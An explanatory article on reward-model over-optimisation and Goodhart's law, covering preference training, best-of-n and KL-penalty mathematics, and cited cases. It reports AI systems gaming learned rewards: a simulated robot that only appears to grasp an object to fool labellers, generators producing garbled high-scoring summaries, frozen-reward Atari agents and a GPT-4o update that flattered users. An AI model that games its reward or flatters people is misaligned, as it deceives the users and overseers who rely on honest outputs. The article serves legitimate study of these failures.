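# Over-optimisation of learned reward models and generative planners

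## How a learned score is trained and then maximised

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output, such as a summary or an answer to a question, and returns a score that predicts how highly people would rate it. Developers use reward models to train language models because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. A second system then searches for outputs with high scores. The search improves the outputs for a while, but if it continues, it can start to find high-scoring outputs of low quality. Over-optimisation is the stage at which true quality keeps falling as the score rises.

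The generator is the system that produces the candidates, and the evaluator is the learned model that scores them. In reinforcement learning, where feedback on its outputs adjusts the generator, researchers call the generator the policy. Evaluators include reward models and judges. A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in words. Some robot planners similarly use a learned score to choose between courses of action.

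The general problem has an older name in economics, Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a paper on British monetary policy that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*, a profile of Goodhart, traces the more familiar wording to Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied the law to learned reward models. A reward model is a measure, and training a generator against it turns it into a target. The law covers several different mechanisms, and one common scheme lists four.

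### From human choices to a number

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a good example of the procedure, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. An existing score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, but it matches human judgement poorly. Asking people to mark every summary on a scale is also unreliable because they give marks inconsistently. The usual solution, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is to show someone two outputs and ask which is better.

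For each post, Stiennon and colleagues gathered summaries from several sources, including the current generator, its earlier version and the post's author. Paid labellers saw these in pairs and picked the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 such choices. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model that could already write summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number.

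A choice between two summaries is not yet a number, so the method needs a rule that connects them. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to lowering the average of this loss over all the pairs:

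loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

A pair that the network ranks correctly by three points adds about 0.05 to the sum, while a pair it ranks wrongly by three points adds about 3.05, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey for statisticians, that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged. A score of 4 therefore means nothing until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of human-written summaries, while Gao and colleagues used the average score of the generator's outputs before optimisation.

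Training constrains the network's scores only for outputs that resemble those in the pairs. Many different settings of its weights would fit the same choices about equally well, but those settings can give very different scores to outputs unlike those in the pairs, which researchers call out of distribution. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their model, which had learned from a small number of comparisons over a "relatively narrow distribution of summaries".

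It is hard to say in advance how narrow. Their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), had been trained only on Reddit posts, yet it agreed with labellers on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). It did worse on some very simple edits. In one test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of stories from a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing mistakes and are not asking for advice. A smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the original summary higher in only 34.3% of cases, compared with 74.5% for the larger one. Many Reddit posts do ask for advice, which may be why the phrase scored well. In another test, which compared a post's title with the same title printed twice, the larger model scored the single title higher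 just 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller.

Few people write summaries like these, so the errors barely affect average accuracy, but searching for high scores does not steer a system away from such summaries.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to general assistants. To build InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained a version of the language model GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then trained a reward model on labellers' rankings, and finally optimised the generator against that reward model. This sequence is what people usually mean by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Most of the comparisons, though, came from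 generators that had not yet gone through the last step, so the reward model was most accurate on the kind of answer that the generator gave before optimisation and would give less often afterwards.

### Two ways to raise the score

The simplest method is best-of-n. The generator produces n outputs for a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The generator's weights do not change. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or squeezing the scale does not change which output is chosen.

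Researchers generally use the KL divergence to measure how far this selection shifts the outputs from those of the original generator. Each output of the optimised system has one probability under that system and another under the original generator. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the first divided by the second, averaged over the optimised system's outputs and measured in nats. Zero means the probabilities have not changed, while at 10 nats a typical output is roughly 22,000 times as probable as it was.

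For best-of-n there is a short formula. Let u stand for the chance that one random draw scores no higher than a given output. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below any given u with probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at that rank. The average logarithm of the factor is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That last average works out at −1/n, and so

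KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The table lists these values beside a limit proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The evaluator scores the chosen output higher than a fresh draw from the original generator at most n/(n+1) of the time.

| Outputs drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate on the evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
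| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The last two rows are sizes that Gao and colleagues used in their experiments. By a hundred draws, the right-hand column has almost no room left to improve. Further draws mainly move the choice deeper into the extreme tail of the score, where the generator's outputs would seldom fall without selection.

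The KL formula is an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues showed, though many papers treat it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a different route. The formula is close to the true value when each possible output is very improbable, as with long passages of text, but it is a poor approximation for short answers. For example, if a generator outputs only yes or no, each half the time, selection can move it at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, from its original distribution, while the formula keeps growing with n.

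Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. It produces outputs, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can go. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the generator receives

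score − β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

The second term, averaged over outputs, is β times the KL divergence. The researchers included it to keep the generator from settling on one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

The best possible generator under this penalty has an exact form:

ideal probability of an output ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

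Substituting this distribution back into the penalised objective shows why. The result is a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the actual generator and the ideal one, so the objective is largest when the two are identical. Real training only approximates this optimum. The setting β determines how strongly a difference in score changes the relative probability of two outputs. If one output scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. An output that the original generator could never produce still has zero probability, whatever its score.

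The score in that exponent is the learned one, including its errors. If the evaluator overrates an output by one point, the output's probability rises exactly as much as if it were really one point better. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a theoretical paper on the KL penalty, starts from the observation that a reward learned from data always has some error, and describes the penalty as a common method used in the hope of getting good results despite that error.

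Best-of-n and PPO move different distances from the starting generator, measured in nats, to reach the same average score. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers rated the two methods' summaries about equally at the same average score, although PPO had moved further. Distance in nats is therefore useful for tracking one method as it proceeds, but it is a poor way to compare the two.

### Three ways for a score to be wrong

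A bad output can get a good score for three separate reasons, which are easy to run together because the results look alike.

The evaluator may mispredict what people would say, as it did with the doubled title, which a person who saw it would have marked down. More training data and a larger model help, though slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

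A hand-written score may leave out something that matters. ROUGE, for example, correctly counts overlapping words, but word overlap is only part of what makes a summary good. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the less trained generators, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the generator trained on human feedback. Collecting more comparisons from labellers would not improve ROUGE, because it does not learn from them.

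Even a reward model that predicted its labellers' judgements perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. In an earlier project that Stiennon and colleagues built on, labellers had rewarded summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that InstructGPT reflects the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

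In the strict sense, over-optimisation of a reward model concerns the model's own prediction errors. Human judges' mistakes first enter through the labels, before any optimisation has begun. They can enter again at the end, when an experimenter asks people whether the optimised outputs are better, and by then the generator may have become good at producing outputs that mislead them.

Gao and colleagues studied prediction error alone by replacing human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model's score is the gold reward, which the experiment defines as true quality. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The score from one of these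 smaller models is the proxy reward, which the generator is optimised to raise. The researchers could measure the gold reward at every stage without paying labellers. Because the gold reward also comes from a learned model, the experiment can show how far a proxy departs from it but not whether it reflects human preferences accurately.

Ordinary training has no gold reward to check against. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course describes how over-optimisation usually appears. The training score keeps climbing and the run looks healthy, while separate tests of the model peak and then decline.

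### When only one side improves

Developers can retrain an evaluator as the generator changes. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which labellers compare outputs from the newest generator, and developers train a new reward model on those comparisons and then optimise the generator against it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* recommends the same cycle. Each round needs new human work, and the summarisation data alone took thousands of hours. The evaluator stays fixed between rounds while optimisation continues to change the generator.

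The gap can also open when a developer pairs a newer, larger generator with an old evaluator, or draws a thousand times as many samples from the same generator. The generator and the reward model were the same size in the summarisation experiments, but the method does not require this. A more capable generator can produce a wider range of outputs, including some that the evaluator mistakenly scores highly. It also produces more good outputs to begin with, so it may need less optimisation. It is not obvious which effect matters more when the generator improves and the evaluator does not.

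## The cases usually cited, and what each one shows

The same few examples recur in discussions of over-optimisation: a robot that only seemed to grasp a ball, game-playing agents, garbled summaries, long-winded chatbots, designed molecules and a racing boat. They include different kinds of failure, and the evidence for them varies a lot. In some cases researchers measured true quality alongside the learned score, while in others someone noticed a problem by watching a video or reading a few outputs.

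A bad result can have causes other than a faulty evaluator. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why an agent might play badly after training on a learned reward. The reward model may fit its data poorly, the agent may fail to maximise the reward, the labellers may make mistakes, or they may want something other than what the researchers measure. Over-optimisation is closest to the first, though the reward model's errors may appear only on inputs unlike its training data.

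### Games that keep their own score

Video games are convenient for studying over-optimisation because researchers can hide the game's score from the agent, train it on a learned reward instead, and then check how many points it earned.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents with learned reward models on seven Atari games and on simulated robots. A person compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, throughout training. In many runs the researchers replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Those labels contain no human error, so it is much easier to tell what caused a failure.

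The method mostly worked. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained directly on the true reward. But the results were poor when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues argue that the agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early play captures just part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses many more points than it wins, so the early clips probably contained few examples of scoring.

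The Atari result usually cited comes from the follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, which covered nine games. Agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a learned reward, with up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the run. Afterwards, the researchers froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

A new agent trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained in the ordinary way, although a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward climbed during training while the real score plummeted. The labels behind these reward models appear to have been simulated, because the reward models came from the "best" runs and only the runs with simulated labels were repeated. If so, human error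 did not contribute to these failures.

The result shows that a generator can over-optimise an evaluator without being a more capable model, as long as it reaches behaviour that the comparisons missed. Each of these reward models had already guided one agent through a successful run, and nothing in the experiment made the second agent more capable. When the first agent found a loophole, clips of the behaviour went to the annotator, and the next version of the reward model scored that behaviour lower. The second agent had no such feedback, so it could keep using any loophole it found.

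Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. In ordinary training, the score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. They concluded that continuing human feedback prevents the problem in Atari games. The published curves for the frozen models show one run for each of the three games, so they are evidence that the failure happens but only weak evidence of how often.

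In the same experiments, agents did clearly worse at Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong with labels from human annotators than with simulated labels. The annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and this feedback trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators also marked the agent down for dying, which doesn't lower the game's score.

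### Summaries that labellers came to dislike

Stiennon and colleagues optimised a range of summary generators against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Summaries have no built-in score, so labellers compared the results with summaries written by the posts' own authors. Light optimisation produced better summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with their preferences.

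Small changes in the penalty β made a large difference to how far the generator moved from its starting point. It ended up 3.8 nats away with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05. The garbled summaries that people often quote come from a far more extreme generator, 250 nats away. Best-of-n could not reach that distance in practice, because it would need about 10^109 draws for each summary by the usual formula.

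One of the posts was by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends with a request to change a "policy" that the post's own summary never mentions. A summary of a different post, about a colleague who watches Netflix all day, also contains "stubbornly postponees" and shares several other phrases with the first. The generator had learned a pattern that scored well for almost any post, although Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still give the rough gist.

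Labellers who saw the summaries optimised for the reward model's score chose against them. Among the language examples, this is the most direct evidence that a reward model can fail on unfamiliar outputs.

It is less clear how much this mattered at the settings the researchers finally used. Their two main generators ended up 14 and 18 nats from where they started, and labellers preferred their summaries to the human-written ones. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs from the generator that had only imitated human summaries, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the generator trained on feedback. Labellers also agreed with each other less often on the second set (60.4%, compared with 70.8%). Those pairs were probably closer in quality and harder to rank, so the reward model's errors don't account for the whole drop.

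The final reward models were also trained on newer data, including about 8,300 comparisons in which both summaries came from a generator that had been optimised against the early reward model, at 9.4 or 19 nats. Because of this retraining cycle, we cannot tell from the early model's curve where quality would have peaked with the later ones.

### Molecules and control scores

Drug researchers similarly train a classifier on laboratory measurements to predict whether a molecule will act on a particular protein, then use a generator to search for molecules that the classifier rates highly. Testing a new molecule in the laboratory is slow, so researchers often have only the classifier's prediction to judge it by.

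Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, found a way to check that opinion without a laboratory. They split the measurements in half and used one half to train the classifier that guided the search. They also trained two classifiers that were not used to guide the search, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. If the search were finding molecules that worked, the scores from all three classifiers should rise together.

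The score that guided the search rose well above both controls. The first control was trained on the same data as the classifier that guided the search, so the gap between them reflects quirks of that particular classifier. Any further gap to the second control reflects quirks of the data. In both cases, part of the generator's gain did not carry over to another, equally reasonable evaluator.

Control scores are still predictions, though. The researchers did not make and test the molecules, and all three classifiers could share a mistake, for example if the original measurements covered only a few chemical families. Part of the gap also has a more ordinary explanation. Two classifiers trained on different halves of a small dataset will disagree about some normal molecules, and choosing the molecules that the first classifier scores highest will favour those it happens to overrate. The experiment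 shows that the optimised score exaggerated the improvement, but not how good or bad the molecules were.

### The grasp that fooled the people watching

The robot example comes from OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), though it is often credited to Christiano and colleagues' paper on the same project. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The post mentions only a manipulator and an object, although people usually describe a simulated hand and a ball.

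The people giving feedback saw a flat video and could not easily judge depth, so they rewarded what looked like success. Nothing in the account suggests that the reward model misjudged what they would approve of. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have further trained it to reward the appearance of success. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators see how far away things were.

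The failures in Pong and with the grasping robot need different remedies, even though they came from the same project and training method. In Pong the labels were accurate, but the reward model needed training on later play. The robot's labels were wrong, and the people giving them needed a better view. Like those people, a language model acting as judge can accept something because it looks right, such as fluent but incorrect arithmetic.

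The evidence for the robot case is a short description and an animation. OpenAI did not report how often the robot failed this way, and the failure was apparent only because someone recognised what they were looking at. The case illustrates well how human feedback can go wrong, but it does not prove that reward models break down on unfamiliar inputs.

### Long answers

Length is harder to classify. People often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer, since it can include more of what matters, so a reward model that learns this preference is wrong only if it gives length more weight than people do.

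By a rough comparison, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model for summarisation favoured length more than their labellers did. The researchers asked labellers to edit summaries to improve them, then showed the edited and original versions to other labellers without saying which was which. When the edit made the summary longer, both the labellers and the reward model preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the labellers preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%.

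Training on that reward did produce longer text. When applied to news articles, the larger model trained on feedback wrote summaries averaging 175 characters, compared with 127 for a similar model trained only to imitate human summaries. Length explained only part of labellers' preference for the feedback-trained model. On Reddit posts, they chose its summaries over human-written ones about 65% of the time after a statistical adjustment for length, roughly five points less than before the adjustment. The task's limit of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) kept the summaries from growing much longer.

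Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on a simple question, listing several possible answers when one was clearly right. They suspected that this came partly from their instructions to labellers to reward humility about what the model did not know. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, a close relative of InstructGPT, in November 2022, it acknowledged that the new model was often too wordy. The company attributed this to over-optimisation and to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more complete.

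Those are different causes, and OpenAI published no measurements to separate them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts wordiness and sycophancy in one category, where a generator amplifies surface features that tend to accompany high scores but do not cause real success. This describes the outputs reasonably well, but it does not settle whether the reward model learned the labellers' judgements inaccurately or learned their habits accurately. A developer would need to know which before deciding whether to collect more labels or rewrite the labelling instructions.

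### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce this behaviour, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

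OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger.

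Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked fine. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

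The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which it had just added to the reward. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a model that flatters them scores higher on both the reward and the test. The offline evaluations did not depend on this feedback, but they did not cover flattery well enough.

OpenAI's account does not establish that the episode was a case of a reward model failing on strange outputs. OpenAI says only that the new signal was "based on" user feedback. It does not say whether it trained a reward model on the thumbs data, and it gives no evidence that the flattering answers were unlike the ones users had rated. Nathan Lambert comes close to blaming a reward model in his lecture for the RLHF Book course, where he describes the thumbs data as acting through one and overpowering the main rewards. His intuition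 is that reinforcement learning will always push on whichever objective is easiest to move.

A simpler explanation that fits OpenAI's disclosures is that many users liked agreeable answers at the moment they clicked, and that the training gave those clicks too much influence. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company similarly admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On this account, the problem lay in the users' feedback and in how the company combined the signals. The case is still valuable because it involves a released product and the developer's own explanation. But OpenAI gave no figures for how sycophantic the model became or how much each change contributed.

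### Why CoastRunners is a different failure

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The player is supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

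The game's programmers wrote the rules for that score, so no part of it was learned, and the game counted every point correctly. The boat's behaviour surprised the researchers, but it could not take the score out of distribution, because a fixed rule has no training examples. The error, which was present before training began, was treating points as a substitute for racing well.

In the Atari experiments, Christiano, Ibarz and their colleagues used the same kind of score in the opposite role, as the true measure of success, and tested whether a learned reward could stand in for it. A score can be an adequate standard in one experiment and a bad objective in another, depending on what the researchers want the agent to do.

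Ibarz and colleagues mention that agents can exploit hand-written rewards as well as learned ones, so CoastRunners is a fair example of Goodhart's law in general. But it is a poor guide to how reward models fail, because anyone could find what the game's score leaves out by reading its rules, and a reward model has no rules to read. Learning a reward from people can even avoid the CoastRunners problem. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a formula to make a simulated robot do a backflip, and they thought the result less elegant than a backflip learned from under an hour of human feedback.

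| Case | How anyone knew the true quality | What it supports | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong with early feedback only | Game score | An evaluator trained on early play can miss part of the goal | That learned rewards usually fail |
| Atari with frozen reward models | Game score | An evaluator can fail on new behaviour without a more capable generator | How often this happens |
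| Over-optimised summaries | Labellers' choices | A reward model can end up mispredicting its own labellers | That quality had already fallen at normal settings |
| Designed molecules | Control classifiers, with no laboratory test | Part of the gain was specific to one evaluator | That the molecules were inactive |
| Robot grasp | Judged by eye | Feedback can reward what merely looks right to people | That the reward model made an error |
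| Long answers | Labellers' choices for summaries; no published measure for ChatGPT | Both labellers and reward models can favour length | Which of them made ChatGPT wordy |
| GPT-4o update | Expert impressions and reactions after launch | Users' immediate approval can be a bad training signal | That unfamiliar outputs fooled a reward model |
| CoastRunners | Judged by eye | A hand-written score can reward the wrong thing | Anything about errors in learned evaluators |

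## Why selecting for a high score also selects for error

An output can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so choosing the highest scorer from a large batch favours both quality and error. Whether true quality eventually falls depends on what the errors look like. Two small calculations show how much this matters.

### Noise alone does not cause a decline

Suppose the true values of a generator's outputs follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the evaluator's score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an expected score of 3.24 × 1.41, about 4.6.

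True value and error enter the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of the chosen output's score. That output has an expected true value of about 2.3, compared with 3.24 if the evaluator made no errors.

When value and error have different variances, the rule becomes

expected true value at a given score = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

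The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value. If the errors had nine times the variance of the true values, best-of-1,000 would still select an output with a true value of about 1.0. Its score of about 10 would be badly misleading, but more draws would improve the choice.

Gao and colleagues describe this as optimisation power being split between the gold reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. Under this model the gold reward cannot fall, but in their experiments it eventually did, so their proxies must have made errors of some other kind.

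### A rare flaw is enough

Now suppose an evaluator has a blind spot. It scores ordinary outputs at exactly their true values, which again follow a standard normal distribution. But one output in a thousand has a flaw that makes the evaluator score it 10, although its true value is −2.

An ordinary output practically never reaches 10, so best-of-n picks a flawed output whenever the batch contains one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999^n. If m(n) is the average of the highest of n standard normal draws, then

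expected true value = 0.999^n × m(n) − 2 × (1 − 0.999^n)

| Outputs drawn (n) | Noisy evaluator: score | Noisy evaluator: true value | Blind spot: chance of picking a flaw | Blind spot: score | Blind spot: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −2.0 |

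With the blind spot, true value peaks at around 80 draws and then falls, while the score keeps climbing. By 1,000 draws the user would do slightly better with a random output.

An ordinary accuracy test would favour the wrong evaluator. When comparing two random outputs, the noisy evaluator would pick the better one 75% of the time, and the one with the blind spot would do so 99.8% of the time. This test mostly measures accuracy on ordinary outputs, but the harm comes from the 0.1% of outputs in the blind spot.

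Under best-of-n, a flaw that scored 10,000 would do no more harm than one that scored 10. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, by contrast, responds to the size of the score, so how well the penalty limits the damage depends heavily on how large the errors can get. With β at 1, the ideal generator would produce flawed outputs 93% of the time. Even at the best setting, with β at about 2.5, the expected true value would reach only 0.3, compared with 2.1 for best-of-80.

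### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) introduced the usual classification of these failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds.

A regressional effect occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise, as with the noisy evaluator above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this kind of effect is the easiest to beat because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. For the noisy evaluator, the correction is to halve every score, which removes the expected overestimate but doesn't change which output ranks first.

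In an extremal effect, selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The evaluator may have learned an oversimplified relationship, just as a straight line can fit part of a curve well, with the error going unnoticed until the search moves far enough for the curvature to matter. The relationship may also really be different at the extremes, or the instrument may fail there, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The blind spot is an extremal effect because a score of 2 means a true value of 2, but a score of 10 means a true value of −2. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

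Causal effects occur when someone intervenes on a proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. The robot that only seemed to grasp its object is another example.

Over-optimisation does not require an adversary. In both calculations above, the generator produces its outputs at random, and any decline comes entirely from the selection. Adversarial effects, by contrast, involve another agent with goals of its own, such as the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

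### How optimisation leaves the training data behind

Developers could probably train away a flaw that occurs once in a thousand outputs. A dataset the size of Stiennon and colleagues' would contain about 130 examples of it, and labellers would mark them down. A flaw that occurs once in a million outputs would most likely not appear in the dataset.

Best-of-1,000 would rarely find the one-in-a-million flaw either, producing it for about one prompt in a thousand. Reinforcement learning can reach the flaw in stages, because each update changes the generator that produces the next batch of samples. If outputs that partly resemble the flaw also score well, they become common first, and the generator then produces the flaw itself more often. If no similar outputs score well, the flaw may stay hidden, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the generator samples.

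A generator does not have to move far to exploit a rare flaw in the reward model. If one in a million of its original outputs had the flaw, a generator that produced only those outputs would be log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from its starting point. The two main summarisation generators moved further than that, which was far enough to find such a flaw, though nothing suggests that they did.

Best-of-1,000 sampling greatly changes the mix of outputs, even without retraining the generator. Outputs in the top 0.1% by score make up 63% of what users see, but the evaluator was trained mostly on comparisons of typical outputs, which selection has made rare.

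### When a KL penalty is not enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* analyses the KL penalty by treating the proxy reward as true value plus error. The result depends on the tails of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas normal distributions have light tails.

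If the original generator's scores are heavy-tailed, another generator can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The proof constructs one by taking all outputs that score above a high threshold t and raising their total probability to about 1/t. Each scores at least t, so together they add at least about one point to the average. The KL divergence, in nats, is roughly 1/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose.

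For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. With t at 1,000, raising the average score by about 1.5 points takes a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. With t at a million, the same gain takes less than 0.0001 nats. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, it would take at least 1.125 nats.

If the true value is light-tailed, a generator that has barely changed produces nearly the same true value as before. The score can then rise without limit and bring no real improvement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimisation is merely useless, and distinguish it from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

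The heavy-tail theorem proves that such a generator exists but not that training will find it. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, when β is fixed, both the score and the distance are more likely to grow during training, which may still improve true value. The risk is greater when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold the divergence at a target. The generator can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme while the quality of its usual outputs falls.

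The theorem applies to a real system only if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed on outputs that the generator can produce. The researchers checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for such errors. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. If a generator used the best one they found for 1% of its outputs, it would move 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points.

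These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, at least in those two models. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so rare extreme scores could still exist among the rest.

Weakening the KL penalty provably lets true value grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. Yet Gao and colleagues observed a decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* favours the explanation that error and true value are not independent, because outputs that exploit the evaluator also tend to be bad. The blind spot fits this pattern, since the largest error belongs to an output worth −2. The paper also allows that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

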